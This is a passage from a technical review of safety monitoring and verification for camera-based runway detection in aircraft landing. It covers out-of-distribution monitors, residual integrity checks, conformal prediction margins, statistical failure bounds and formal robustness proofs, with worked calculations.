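| Roll and yaw | Up to 10 degrees either way |
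| Pitch | −8 to 0 degrees |

Engineers can verify such fixed rules the way they verify ordinary software. But the ODD also requires clear daylight, which the monitor can't check because the dataset contains no weather records. The monitor also needs a position from satellite navigation or a similar source, which may be unavailable when a crew relies on the camera as a backup. Using the camera's own position estimate instead would be circular, because a wrong estimate would pass if it fell inside the cone.

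The image monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. The team fitted a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and set limits that exclude the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is outside its limits.

If the limits exclude the lowest and highest 1% of values for each of the four properties, they would reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. The monitor rejected 19% of the clean test images, which show other runways and include some views from outside the cone. New airports apparently look unusual by this measure even in clear weather and with the same renderer.

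The feature monitor examines the numbers that the detector computes just before its output. The team collected these numbers for every correct detection in the training images, divided the detections into groups, and recorded the range of each number within each group. The monitor accepts a new detection only if all its numbers fall within the ranges of at least one group. For example, if there were only two numbers and one group, with correct detections at (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6), the ranges would be 2 to 4 and 5 to 7. The monitor would reject a new detection at (3, 9) because 9 is outside the second range. It would accept one at (2, 7), although none of the three correct detections had that combination.

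### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an image on which the detector is wrong, or reject one on which the detector is right. Dario and colleagues use three measures to score both, each a share of all test images:

- Safety gain is the share of images on which the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
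- Availability cost is the share on which the detector was right and the monitor rejected the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor, which was 20.2% on the clean test set. The table gives the results for each combination of monitors:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
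| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Position and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| Position and feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Image and feature | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of the images, but they also rejected 31.1% of the images even though the detector had handled them correctly.

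The three monitors did only slightly better than chance at reducing undetected errors. Together they rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have left undetected errors on 12.0% of all images. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted.

About 38% of the images the feature monitor rejected contained an error, compared with 22% for the position monitor and 21% for the image monitor. Random rejection would give 20.2%, so the position and image monitors did barely better than chance.

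Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain of 9.7% is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%. But three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates as the real ones, would together have reached 8.6%. The combined gain is therefore weak evidence that each monitor finds a different kind of error. The position monitor may still be worth having because the detector isn't guaranteed to work outside the approach cone, even if it happens to perform well there.

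### Results on corrupted images

The team also ran the image and feature monitors on the test images with artificial corruption. The position monitor played no part, because adding fog or noise to an image leaves the recorded position of the aircraft unchanged. The table shows some of the results for the image monitor alone:

| Corruption | Images rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
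|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, small | 99.8% | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 100% | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |
| Defocus, small | 34.0% | 7.3% | 17.3% | 26.7% |
| Defocus, medium | 100% | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Fog, small | 40.0% | 8.9% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Fog, large | 94.7% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 19.4% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Frosted blur, large | 71.7% | 28.4% | 12.4% | 43.3% |

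Under heavy noise, the image monitor rejected every image, so its residual hazard was zero. Its availability cost was low only because the detector was right on 18.4% of the images, which left few correct predictions to reject. Under light noise, the monitor also rejected almost every image, but the availability cost was 67.9% because the detector was still right on most of them.

Under medium frosted blur, the monitor missed 85% of the errors. It rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as when they were clean. Random rejection at this rate would have caught slightly more errors. The reason may be that frosted blur works partly by swapping nearby pixels, which breaks up the straight edges of a runway but leaves the brightness, saturation and entropy of the whole image nearly unchanged.

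The feature monitor caught few errors on corrupted images. Under heavy noise, 81.6% of all images had errors, but the monitor rejected only a small share of these, equal to 4.7% of all images. This is probably because it examines the boxes the detector has drawn. If noise stops the detector from drawing any box, the monitor has nothing to compare with its stored ranges.

Under medium frosted blur, adding the feature monitor to the image monitor lowered the residual hazard from 32.7% to 27.5% but raised the availability loss from 13.4% to 21.4%.

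Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because such conditions are rare. This is reasonable for a failing sensor but less so for fog, because airlines rely on automatic landing most when visibility is poor. In the heaviest artificial fog, the monitor rejected nearly all of the images, although the detector was right on 70.7% of them. The team itself considers the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

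### Checking the corners against the runway

The surveyed shape of the runway can also be used as a test, because four correct corner positions must match a view of that shape from some possible camera pose. In August 2025, Valentin and colleagues built a monitor on this principle by adapting receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver needs a minimum number of satellites to compute its position, and it can use any extra ones to check whether all the signals are consistent.

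The check starts with predicted uncertainty. For each corner, the network outputs a horizontal and a vertical position, each with a standard deviation σ that describes how large the error is likely to be. Nobody labels the correct σ. The network learns it from a training penalty, which for an error e in one coordinate is

e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.00 for a predicted σ of 1, 1.19 for σ = 2 and 1.51 for σ = 4, so it is lowest when σ matches the error. The error on a new image is unknown, but the network can learn how large its errors usually are on images that look similar.

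Next, the pose solver finds the camera pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ. The system then projects the surveyed corners back into the image from this pose. The differences between the predicted and the reprojected corners are the residuals. If Δu and Δv are the horizontal and vertical residuals of a corner, the system computes

S = Σ [ (Δu / σᵤ)² + (Δv / σᵥ)² ]

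over the four corners. A residual of 3 pixels adds 9 to the sum if σ is 1 pixel, but only 1 if σ is 3 pixels.

Four corners give eight measurements, and the pose has six unknowns. The solver adjusts those six to bring the reprojected corners as close as possible to the predicted ones, which leaves two independent ways for the two sets to disagree. For example, the widths of the near and far ends of the runway must both be consistent with the same distance.

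If the errors are random and have the predicted sizes, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of two squared random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For two degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding a value s has a simple formula:

P(S > s) = exp(−s / 2)

Setting this equal to the acceptable false-alarm rate α gives the threshold s = −2 ln α. An approach filmed at 20 frames per second has about 1,600 frames, so three possible choices of α give these results:

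| False-alarm rate per frame | Threshold for S | False alarms in 1,600 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.99 | 80 |
| 1% | 9.21 | 16 |
| 0.001% | 23.03 | 0.016 |

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use the last of these rates in their worked example. A frame with S = 12 would fail the test at the 1% setting but pass at 0.001%.

The system rejects the corners if S is greater than the threshold. Valentin and colleagues state this rule in their text, but their printed algorithm appears to reverse it. The algorithm rejects the corners if the height of the chi-squared curve at S is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the curve is highest at S = 0, so this version would reject the best fits and accept the worst. The 2026 follow-up by Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, written by several of the same researchers, uses the rule from the text.

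### Pixel errors, calibration and a simulated fault

Valentin and colleagues trained three networks of different designs on images from the first LARD, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. With the probability-weighted average, the networks had a mean error between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels with an ordinary output layer. All of them processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

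Errors at a new airport would probably be larger than these. The team held out a random part of LARD's training images for the test, so views of the same runways almost certainly appeared in both the training and test sets.

Of the results, the predicted σ matters most for the residual test. It was typically about 1 pixel and matched the actual errors well, but it was slightly too small, so the team suggests increasing each σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

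This correction has a large effect on the false-alarm rate. If the actual errors are 20% larger than predicted, every value of S is 44% larger than it should be. At the threshold of 9.21, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 4.1%. At 23.03, it rises from 0.001% to 0.034%, or from one false alarm in about sixty approaches to one in every two. If σ is too large, S is too small, and more real faults go undetected.

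To test whether the check detects a fault, the team simulated one on every test image by moving the far corners 184 m closer, the size of a mistake the network had made. They then recomputed S. The new values were clearly separated from those for the unaltered predictions, which closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve.

A simple calculation suggests that the check separates this fault less clearly at some distances and with some cameras. For an aircraft 3 km from a 3 km runway, with a LARD 2.0 image and σ = 1 pixel, moving the far end 184 m closer makes it 0.2 pixels wider and 0.8 pixels lower in the image. A solver that also estimates attitude can reproduce the 0.8-pixel shift by placing the aircraft about 6 m lower and adjusting its pitch. Only the extra 0.2 pixels of width remains as evidence of the fault, and it raises the average of S from 2 to 2.02.

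The images in the 2025 test came from much larger originals, about 3,000 pixels wide, which makes the mismatch easier to measure. Even at that width, with the same field of view, the mismatch is below one pixel at 3 km. Valentin and colleagues do not report results by distance, so it is unclear how early in an approach the check starts to work.

### Errors that fit a wrong pose

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues explain this weakness by splitting any set of corner errors into two parts. The first part looks like a change of pose, so the solver absorbs it into the computed position and orientation, leaving no residual. Only the second part, which fits no pose, contributes to S. The errors that distort the computed position most are therefore often the hardest to detect.

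With four corners and an unknown attitude, the method can monitor faults in only one corner at a time. The remaining three corners supply six measurements, just enough to determine the pose. If two corners are wrong, the other two supply only four measurements, which many poses fit. The 184 m fault affects two corners, and haze that hides the far end of the runway would too. Detecting simultaneous faults in any two points requires at least five points.

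Errors that all the corners share are even harder to detect. A solver that estimates attitude treats the half-degree camera turn as a change of heading, so S stays the same. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the test detects less as the corner errors become more correlated, and detects nothing when they are perfectly correlated.

The test also misses the error when haze moves all four corner estimates 2% of the way towards the middle of the runway. In a LARD 2.0 image taken from 3 km, the corners projected from the best-fitting pose are less than a tenth of a pixel from the shifted estimates, but the computed distance is about 65 m too long.

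The check is stronger if inertial sensors supply the attitude. The solver then has only three unknowns, which leaves 8 − 3 = 5 degrees of freedom. The thresholds become 15.1 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 30.9 for 0.001%. At 3 km and with σ = 1 pixel, the residuals from the turned camera add about 24 to S, which averages 5 without a fault. The test would reject most frames at the 1% threshold and fewer than half at the 0.001% threshold.

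More points also help if their errors have different causes. Threshold markings and points along the runway edges would add measurements without adding unknowns, but a layer of fog or a survey error could shift many of them together.

### Uncertainty learned in clear air

The residual test compares the corner errors with the predicted σ, so any mistake in σ affects its result. Klushyn and colleagues also predict an uncertainty for each corner, but they do it by adding layers to an already trained detector. They freeze the detector, train the new layers to predict the size and direction of its errors, and then scale these predictions to match the errors on a separate set of images. On images that resembled the training data, the predicted uncertainties matched the corner errors well.

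They did not reliably do so in the fog at Charlotte. The extra layers had learned which image features, such as a small or partly hidden runway, go with large errors. This training doesn't determine what they should output for an image whose features are missing or distorted in a new way. The scaling step can't fix this, because it uses images from the conditions the engineers expected.

Suppose fog makes the corner errors five times as large, but the network still predicts σ = 1 pixel. If the errors are random and independent, S becomes 25 times as large on average. One might expect the test to reject almost every frame, but with two degrees of freedom, small values of S are common. The share of frames that pass is

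1 − exp(−s / (2 · 25))

which is 17% for the threshold of 9.21 and 37% for 23.03. The filter would treat the positions from these frames as five times more precise than they are. Adding up S over ten frames would catch such errors almost every time, provided that they vary from one frame to the next.

If the network does predict a larger σ in fog, S stays small and the test accepts the corners. This is correct because the filter gives a measurement with a large σ little weight. A small S therefore means only that the errors are consistent with the predicted uncertainty, whether that uncertainty is small or large.

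Klushyn and colleagues also tried removing corners with high predicted uncertainty before computing the position, which improved the match between predicted and actual errors. In a system that also has to estimate attitude, removing even one corner would disable the residual test. The remaining three corners give six measurements for six unknowns, so there is usually a pose that fits them exactly, and S is zero even if the corners are wrong.

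The position uncertainty was less accurate than the corner uncertainties, even on familiar images. The calculation that converts corner uncertainties into position uncertainty has two problems that better corner uncertainties would not fix. It assumes that small changes in the image have a proportional effect on the position, which is a poor approximation for a distant runway, and it treats the camera's mounting and lens data as exact.

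The researchers warn against using their uncertainty estimates as a complete safety signal and recommend adding other checks. One option is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, because outputs that match on familiar images may differ on unfamiliar ones. Other options are to monitor the input, as Dario and colleagues do, or to compare the position estimated from the camera with the one from the rest of the navigation system.

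### What the aircraft does after a rejection

Rejecting a single frame costs almost nothing, because the filter can skip it and use the next one a twentieth of a second later.

If the rejections continue, the system has to stop using the camera. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues base this decision on the protection level, the limit that the position error should exceed only very rarely. When the protection level is greater than the largest error the landing can tolerate, the system marks the camera as unavailable and other instruments take over. The protection level grows in proportion to σ, so fog raises it only if fog also raises the network's predicted uncertainty.

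This response works if another instrument is available. When the crew is using the camera because satellite navigation is jammed and the runway has no working ILS, they can only land by eye or go around.

Shifted input is easier to handle on the ground than during the approach, because a taxiing aircraft can slow down. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tests two ways for an aircraft using the taxiing network TaxiNet to respond when a failure detector flags an image. The aircraft either steers by GPS or slows gradually until it receives an acceptable image. In the examples where the original controller left the runway, slowing down kept the aircraft safe. The failure detector also flagged an image that the controller could have used, but on the ground such a mistake delays the aircraft by only a few seconds.

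A small drone can also interrupt a landing with little consequence. In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025), a drone that can't confirm its landing marker aborts, then searches again or returns home. The designers put safety ahead of completing the landing and accepted that strict checks cause more aborted landings in poor visibility.

An airliner cannot stop or hover, so the consequences of a false alarm depend on the aircraft's height. At 6 km from the runway, the crew has more than a minute to change to another instrument or prepare to land by eye. At 280 m from the threshold on a 3-degree path, the aircraft is about 31 m above the runway and crosses the threshold four seconds later. A go-around from this height is a standard manoeuvre, but the crew must start it immediately, and the aircraft keeps sinking briefly while the engines build up thrust.

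Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several rejections in a row. Dario and colleagues' three monitors together rejected 39% of the clean images that the detector had handled correctly. If these rejections were independent, the monitors would reject all ten frames in less than one in 10,000 ten-frame sequences of such images. Ten frames take half a second, during which the aircraft flies 35 m and descends about 2 m.

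But consecutive frames show the same runway in the same light. If a pale desert runway is too bright for the image monitor in one frame, it will probably be too bright in the next hundred. In the extreme case, the monitors would reject every frame on 39% of the approaches that the detector could have handled, so waiting for ten rejections would make no difference.

Even a very low false-alarm rate can cause many needless go-arounds across an airline. A detector that processes about 1,600 frames per approach, with an independent 0.001% chance of a false alarm on each, would raise a false alarm on about 1.6% of approaches. If crews went around after every alarm, an airline with 1,000 approaches a day would fly about 16 needless go-arounds daily. If a real fault occurred on one approach in 10,000, more than 99% of the alarms would be false, and crews might start to ignore them.

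Going around doesn't help if the condition that made the monitor reject the images is still there. After a burst of glare, a second approach a few minutes later may succeed. In steady fog, the monitor would probably reject the images again, and the crew would have to divert to another airport.

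## Bounding the error: statistical guarantees and formal proofs

A test measures the error on a fixed set of images, but a safety argument requires a limit on the error for new images. Engineers can use statistics to extend a test result to new images from the same distribution, and they can prove mathematically that the error stays small for every image in a defined set.

### How many flawless tests a failure rate requires

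Suppose a landing system fails on an unknown share p of approaches. The probability that it completes n independent approaches without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3 / n

| Approaches without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 38 | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
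| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row uses the number of real approaches in Fritsch and colleagues' test set. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so showing a failure rate of at most 0.01% would take about 47,000 approaches instead of 30,000.

The formula works for any kind of network, but only if the tests meet three strict conditions. The test approaches must be independent, so successive frames of one landing don't count as separate tests. They must come from the same mix of airports, weather, light and cameras as the approaches in service. The system must also stay the same, because retraining changes p and the count of test approaches has to restart.

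The mix of conditions matters most under distribution shift. If 300 of the 30,000 flawless approaches took place in fog, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.01% for the whole mix but 1% for fog alone. An airline that used the system mainly in fog could rely only on the 1% bound.

### An estimate from chosen simulations

Tens of thousands of test flights would be very expensive. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) tried to use far fewer tests by choosing them carefully. Two of the three worked at Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft.

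Their method needs a list of the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), with a probability for each value. A simulator renders the view at a chosen point in this domain, and the detector either finds the runway or fails. A statistical model predicts the failure probability everywhere else from the results so far and helps choose the next points to simulate. Finally, the program averages the predicted failure probability over the whole domain, giving more weight to common conditions.

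Durand and colleagues demonstrated this with only two conditions, the glide path angle and the distance to the runway. They deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, when the estimated failure rate was 0.58%, above their example requirement of 0.01% per approach. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) of the runway, where it would meet the requirement.

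The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. In the example, short distances are the most likely, and only about 18% of the probability lies between 2 and 4 nautical miles. But an aircraft flying its last 4 nautical miles at constant speed spends half that time more than 2 miles out. The suggested remedy implies that nearly all the failures occur in that stretch. If they are spread evenly over it, giving every distance the same weight would raise the estimate from 0.58% to about 1.6% for the same detector and simulated images.

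The result is also an estimate, not an upper bound like 3 / n. Its accuracy depends on how well the statistical model fills the gaps between simulated points and how closely the simulator resembles real flight. The requirement applies to a whole approach, but each simulated test covers a single position, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The real test set contained 3,488 images from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one independent test, even a result with no failures would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 28% on the failure rate.

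Durand and colleagues also propose removing the shift caused by new airports instead of bounding it. They would train the detector on every runway where the aircraft will operate, including those at the 65 airports that Xwing's own cargo airline serves. The detector could still encounter weather that was missing from its training data.

### Conformal prediction on runway boxes

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to each prediction, based on the network's errors on a separate set of labelled images, the calibration set. Unlike the corner uncertainties of Valentin and colleagues, a conformal margin doesn't depend on the accuracy of the network's own error estimates.

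Take only the left side of the runway box. For each calibration image, engineers measure how many pixels of the runway the predicted box cuts off on that side, and use a negative number if the box extends beyond the runway. Suppose nine images give these values, in order:

−3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9

For 80% coverage, the required rank is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8; a fractional result would be rounded up. The eighth value is 6, so the system moves the left side of every new box outwards by 6 pixels. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than 6 pixels.

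This argument requires the images to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. It holds for any network, even with a small calibration set.

Zouzou and colleagues chose a target coverage of 70%, which allows an error on 30% of the runway boxes, and split that allowance equally among the four sides of the box, giving each 7.5%. The probability that at least one side cuts off part of the runway is then at most 4 × 7.5% = 30%. This calculation counts a box twice if it fails on two sides, so the actual coverage tends to exceed the target.

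The tests ran two small YOLO detectors on the first version of the LARD dataset. A fixed margin adds the same number of pixels to every box, while a proportional margin grows with the size of the box. In the last column of the table, a box counts only if it also contains the entire runway.

| Detector | Coverage | Mean margin per side | mAP | mAP if the box must contain the runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
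| YOLOv5, original boxes | – | – | 0.969 | 0.008 |
| YOLOv5, fixed margin | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 0.927 | 0.569 |
| YOLOv5, proportional margin | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 0.962 | 0.558 |
| YOLOv6, original boxes | – | – | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| YOLOv6, fixed margin | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 0.951 | 0.558 |
| YOLOv6, proportional margin | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 0.967 | 0.527 |

All four versions exceeded the 70% target. The original detectors scored close to 1 on the usual measure but close to 0 when the box had to contain the whole runway. A tight box fails this stricter test if even one side falls inside the runway's true edge. If each side were independently as likely to fall just inside the edge as just outside it, only 1 box in 16 would pass.

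Most of the original boxes cut off only a little of the true box. Zouzou and colleagues also averaged the score over requirements ranging from containing 80% of the true box to containing all of it. On this average, the original detectors scored 0.469 and 0.519, and the versions with margins scored between 0.807 and 0.822.

Even with margins, the scores in the last column stay below 0.6. A box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a false detection and a missed runway, so 76% coverage lowers precision and recall to about 0.76 each. Their product is 0.58, close to the measured scores.

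The fixed margin lowers the ordinary mAP more because it is too large for distant runways. For YOLOv5, it adds about 21 pixels to the width and 14 to the height. A perfect box of 40 by 40 pixels becomes 61 by 54, which is safe to crop, but its IoU falls to 0.49, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

### The calibration split and the 70% target

Zouzou explains in her thesis that the team used 80% of the 2,315 test images (about 1,852) for calibration and the other 20% (about 463) for evaluation. With 463 images, the standard error of the coverage is about 2 percentage points, so the differences between the four versions could be due to chance.

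The team sampled both parts from the same pool and doesn't mention keeping all images of a runway in the same part. Views of the same runway, and frames from the same landing video, may therefore appear in both. The measured coverage shows that the method works on images like those in the calibration set, but not whether it works at a new airport.

The calibration uses only boxes that match a runway with an IoU of at least 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover runways that the detector misses. If a detector finds 95% of runways and its enlarged boxes fully contain 76% of those, the next stage receives a complete runway in 72% of cases.

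A target of 70% is useful for demonstrating the method but much too low for landing. A stricter target needs more calibration images, because the required rank must not exceed the number of images. With four sides and an allowed error rate α, the smallest usable number is

n = 4 / α − 1

To supply a finite margin, the method needs at least 79 images for 95% coverage and 39,999 for an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Both figures depend on the images being exchangeable. Zouzou accepts this assumption for separate images but not for a video stream, where she would use conformal prediction only to evaluate a detector.

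Bougacha and colleagues mention that users could add conformal guarantees to the evaluation of LARD 2.0. Its parallel runways would make this harder. Zouzou and colleagues tested images with one labelled runway each, and they expect overlapping boxes to cause problems in busier scenes.

### What shift does to the guarantee

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. "The enlarged box contains the runway" is such an event. Moving from the calibration distribution P to the service distribution Q can therefore lower the coverage by at most this distance:

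coverage in service ≥ target coverage − TV(P, Q)

If 10% of the images in service come from a condition absent from the calibration set and the rest are unchanged, the distance is at most 0.1, so a 95% guarantee may drop to 85%. If the enlarged box fails on every image from the new condition, the coverage is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, almost the same figure.

On a foggy approach, the distance can reach 1, and then there is no longer any guarantee. Engineers also can't estimate it reliably from a limited number of images, because there are so many possible pixel patterns. They can calculate a useful limit only if they know what share of the images is new.

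Even without distribution shift, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all images. If coverage were 80% in clear air and zero in fog, a set of 90% clear and 10% foggy images would still reach 72% overall and meet a 70% target.

### Reweighting known conditions

If the mix of conditions changes in a known way, engineers can correct the margin without collecting new images. They give each calibration image a weight equal to the ratio of its probability in service to its probability in the calibration set:

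w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Suppose a calibration set contains 900 day images and 100 dusk images, but half of an airline's approaches take place at dusk. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each dusk image a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Engineers then choose the margin at which the covered images carry 95% of the total weight. To keep the example simple, it uses one margin for all four sides:

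| Margin | Covered by day | Covered at dusk | Calibration mix | Airline's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 98% | 68% | 95% | 83% |
| 16 pixels | 99.5% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 95% |

The unweighted method would choose the 10-pixel margin and cover only 83% of the airline's runways. The weighted method chooses 16 pixels.

The correction makes the calibration set less informative because the result depends mostly on the 100 dusk images. The weighted set of 1,000 images provides about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

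Reweighting fails for a condition with no calibration images, because computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. It also assumes a covariate shift, so it can't help when snow leaves the correct runway corners undefined. Engineers who don't know the mix of conditions in service have to estimate the weights from unlabelled flight images, and errors in those estimates lower the coverage further.

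### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

The theory of domain adaptation, the field that studies how to transfer a model from one kind of data to another, offers a bound for conditions without labels. In its basic form, it applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a crop contains a runway:

error in fog ≤ error in clear air + D / 2 + λ

D measures how differently networks of a given design can behave on clear and foggy images. It is twice the largest change, from one set of images to the other, in how often any two such networks disagree, and calculating it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single network of that design could achieve on clear and foggy images.

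Suppose the error in clear air is 5% and D / 2 is 10%, so the bound is 15% plus λ. In thin haze, λ might be only 2%, because one network can work well in both clear air and haze. It might be 40% in fog that hides the runway, since no network can detect a runway that isn't visible. Engineers need labelled foggy images to determine which case applies, and they could use those same images to measure the detector's error directly.

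D is also a problem because a set of large, flexible networks usually contains two that agree on every clear image and disagree on nearly every foggy one. D / 2 is then close to 100%, so the bound puts no useful limit on the error.

### Proving a limit with interval bounds

The aviation software standard DO-178C states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors, as Valentin and colleagues point out. Formal verification instead proves a property for every input in a defined set, including untested ones.

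Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of every later number in the network. Suppose a unit in the network computes max(0, 2a − b) from two pixels, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when a is small and b is large, and highest in the opposite case:

2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

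Every possible output lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so these bounds are valid, but they can be much too wide. If the brightness of the whole image changes, a and b change by the same amount, δ. Starting from a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the output is 0.8 + δ, so with δ between −0.1 and 0.1, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9. Plain intervals don't capture the fact that both pixels depend on the same change, and the excess width grows from layer to layer. CROWN, a tighter method, tracks how each number depends on the input.

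Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) applied such methods to runway boxes in *Verification for Object Detection*. In their technique, IBP IoU (also called VerifIoU), an existing verification program first calculates a range for each side of the box. A new step then finds the lowest IoU of any box within those ranges.

Suppose the true box measures 40 by 40 pixels. The left side of the predicted box could lie up to 3 pixels inside or outside the true box, the right side up to 2 pixels either way, the bottom from 3 pixels inside to 2 outside, and the top from 2 pixels inside to 1 outside. The IoU rises as a side moves towards its true position, so the worst box must have every side at one end of its range, which leaves 16 combinations to check. The worst is the smallest box, 35 by 35 pixels, with an IoU of 1,225 / 1,600 = 0.77. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the proof succeeds for that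 threshold.

A naive calculation bounds the overlap and the box area separately. It combines the smallest overlap (1,225) with the largest box (45 × 43 = 1,935), although no single box has both. This gives a lower bound of 1,225 / (1,600 + 1,935 − 1,225) = 0.53. With slightly wider ranges, the naive proof would fail even though the worst box that could actually occur would still be acceptable.

### What VerifIoU proved on LARD

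Cohen and colleagues used 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from about 610 m to 2 km before the runway. They reduced the images to 256 by 256 pixels and ran them through a small six-layer network with three convolutional layers. The network outputs one box without a confidence score, so the proof doesn't have to deal with several candidate boxes.

They then allowed three kinds of change. Noise can alter each pixel separately, a brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. The table shows the share of images for which CROWN could prove an IoU of at least 0.5. The grey levels are based on an assumed pixel range of 0 to 1, since the paper doesn't state the scale.

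| Change | Size | Grey levels out of 255 | Proofs with the exact IoU limit | Proofs with the naive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 1.0 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 2.0 | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | depends on the pixel | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | depends on the pixel | 38.1% | 13.4% |

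Plain intervals inside the network never produced a single proof. The exact IoU limit clearly helps, and it adds hardly any computing time.

The percentages for noise and brightness correspond to 36 images, not 40. The other four may have had poor bounding boxes before any change. The contrast percentages match neither total. The printed contrast formula would multiply the image by 0.01, making it almost black, so the intended change is presumably 1%.

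Cohen and colleagues list proofs for the whole set that cover noise up to 0.0002, brightness changes up to 0.002 and contrast changes up to 0.005. On a scale from 0 to 1, the brightness change is half a grey level and the noise is a twentieth of one, compared with camera noise of 2 levels in an earlier example, which is 40 times as large. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead, the changes are 255 times smaller. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one full level in some pixel, so the noise proof covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

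Real haze is also far outside the range covered by the proof. A contrast loss of 0.5% over 1 km corresponds to a visibility of 600 km. This comparison is rough because haze also adds light to the image, but even the clearest air over an airport reduces contrast by more than 0.5% over that distance.

The proofs were weakest for distant runways. In one example, a brightness change of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed IoU to only 0.34. This seems to conflict with the proofs listed for the whole set, unless the image was not in that set. The low value shows only that the method could not rule out a poor bounding box, although Cohen and colleagues treat it as a sign of an unstable network.

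### From the box to the corners

A box with an IoU of 0.5 can still cut off two corners, so the proof doesn't ensure a usable crop.

Cohen and colleagues compare their results with the ranges that another group proved in 2023 for a network that locates runway keypoints. They take the smaller range for each type of change to cover both stages. The combined limit for noise is 0.00000001, 20,000 times smaller than the limit for the box alone, and the combined limit for brightness is 0.00005, about a hundredth of a grey level.

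Taking the smaller range as proven for the whole system is too optimistic, because a change in brightness can move the box and give the corner network a different crop. The proof for the corners would have to cover every crop that the first stage could produce.

Verification becomes slower and less precise as networks grow. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports this problem with an Airbus prototype that classifies objects on the runway. The study checked three kinds of image change and saved computing time because a proof for a large range of change also covers every smaller range within it. Its next steps were larger networks, sharper images, and simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast.

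### Stronger methods from 2026

One-pixel errors in the runway corners can be almost harmless or shift the computed position by more than 100 m, depending on how they combine. A proof that limits each corner's error separately can only rule out the harmful combinations by also ruling out the almost harmless ones.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify all keypoints together. Engineers specify which combinations of keypoint errors are acceptable. The method calculates a set that contains every score map the network could produce, and searches it for a map whose highest points give an unacceptable combination of errors. If none exists, the network is robust for that image. If the search finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains score maps that the network can't produce.

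The method allows any blend of an original image with several altered versions. Engineers could use a clear image and a foggy rendering of it, but blending them thins the fog equally at every distance, which doesn't happen in real fog. Luo and Liu illustrate the method with a parked aircraft, not a runway. The method also assumes that the network picks the highest point of each score map, whereas Valentin and colleagues' corner network computes a weighted average.

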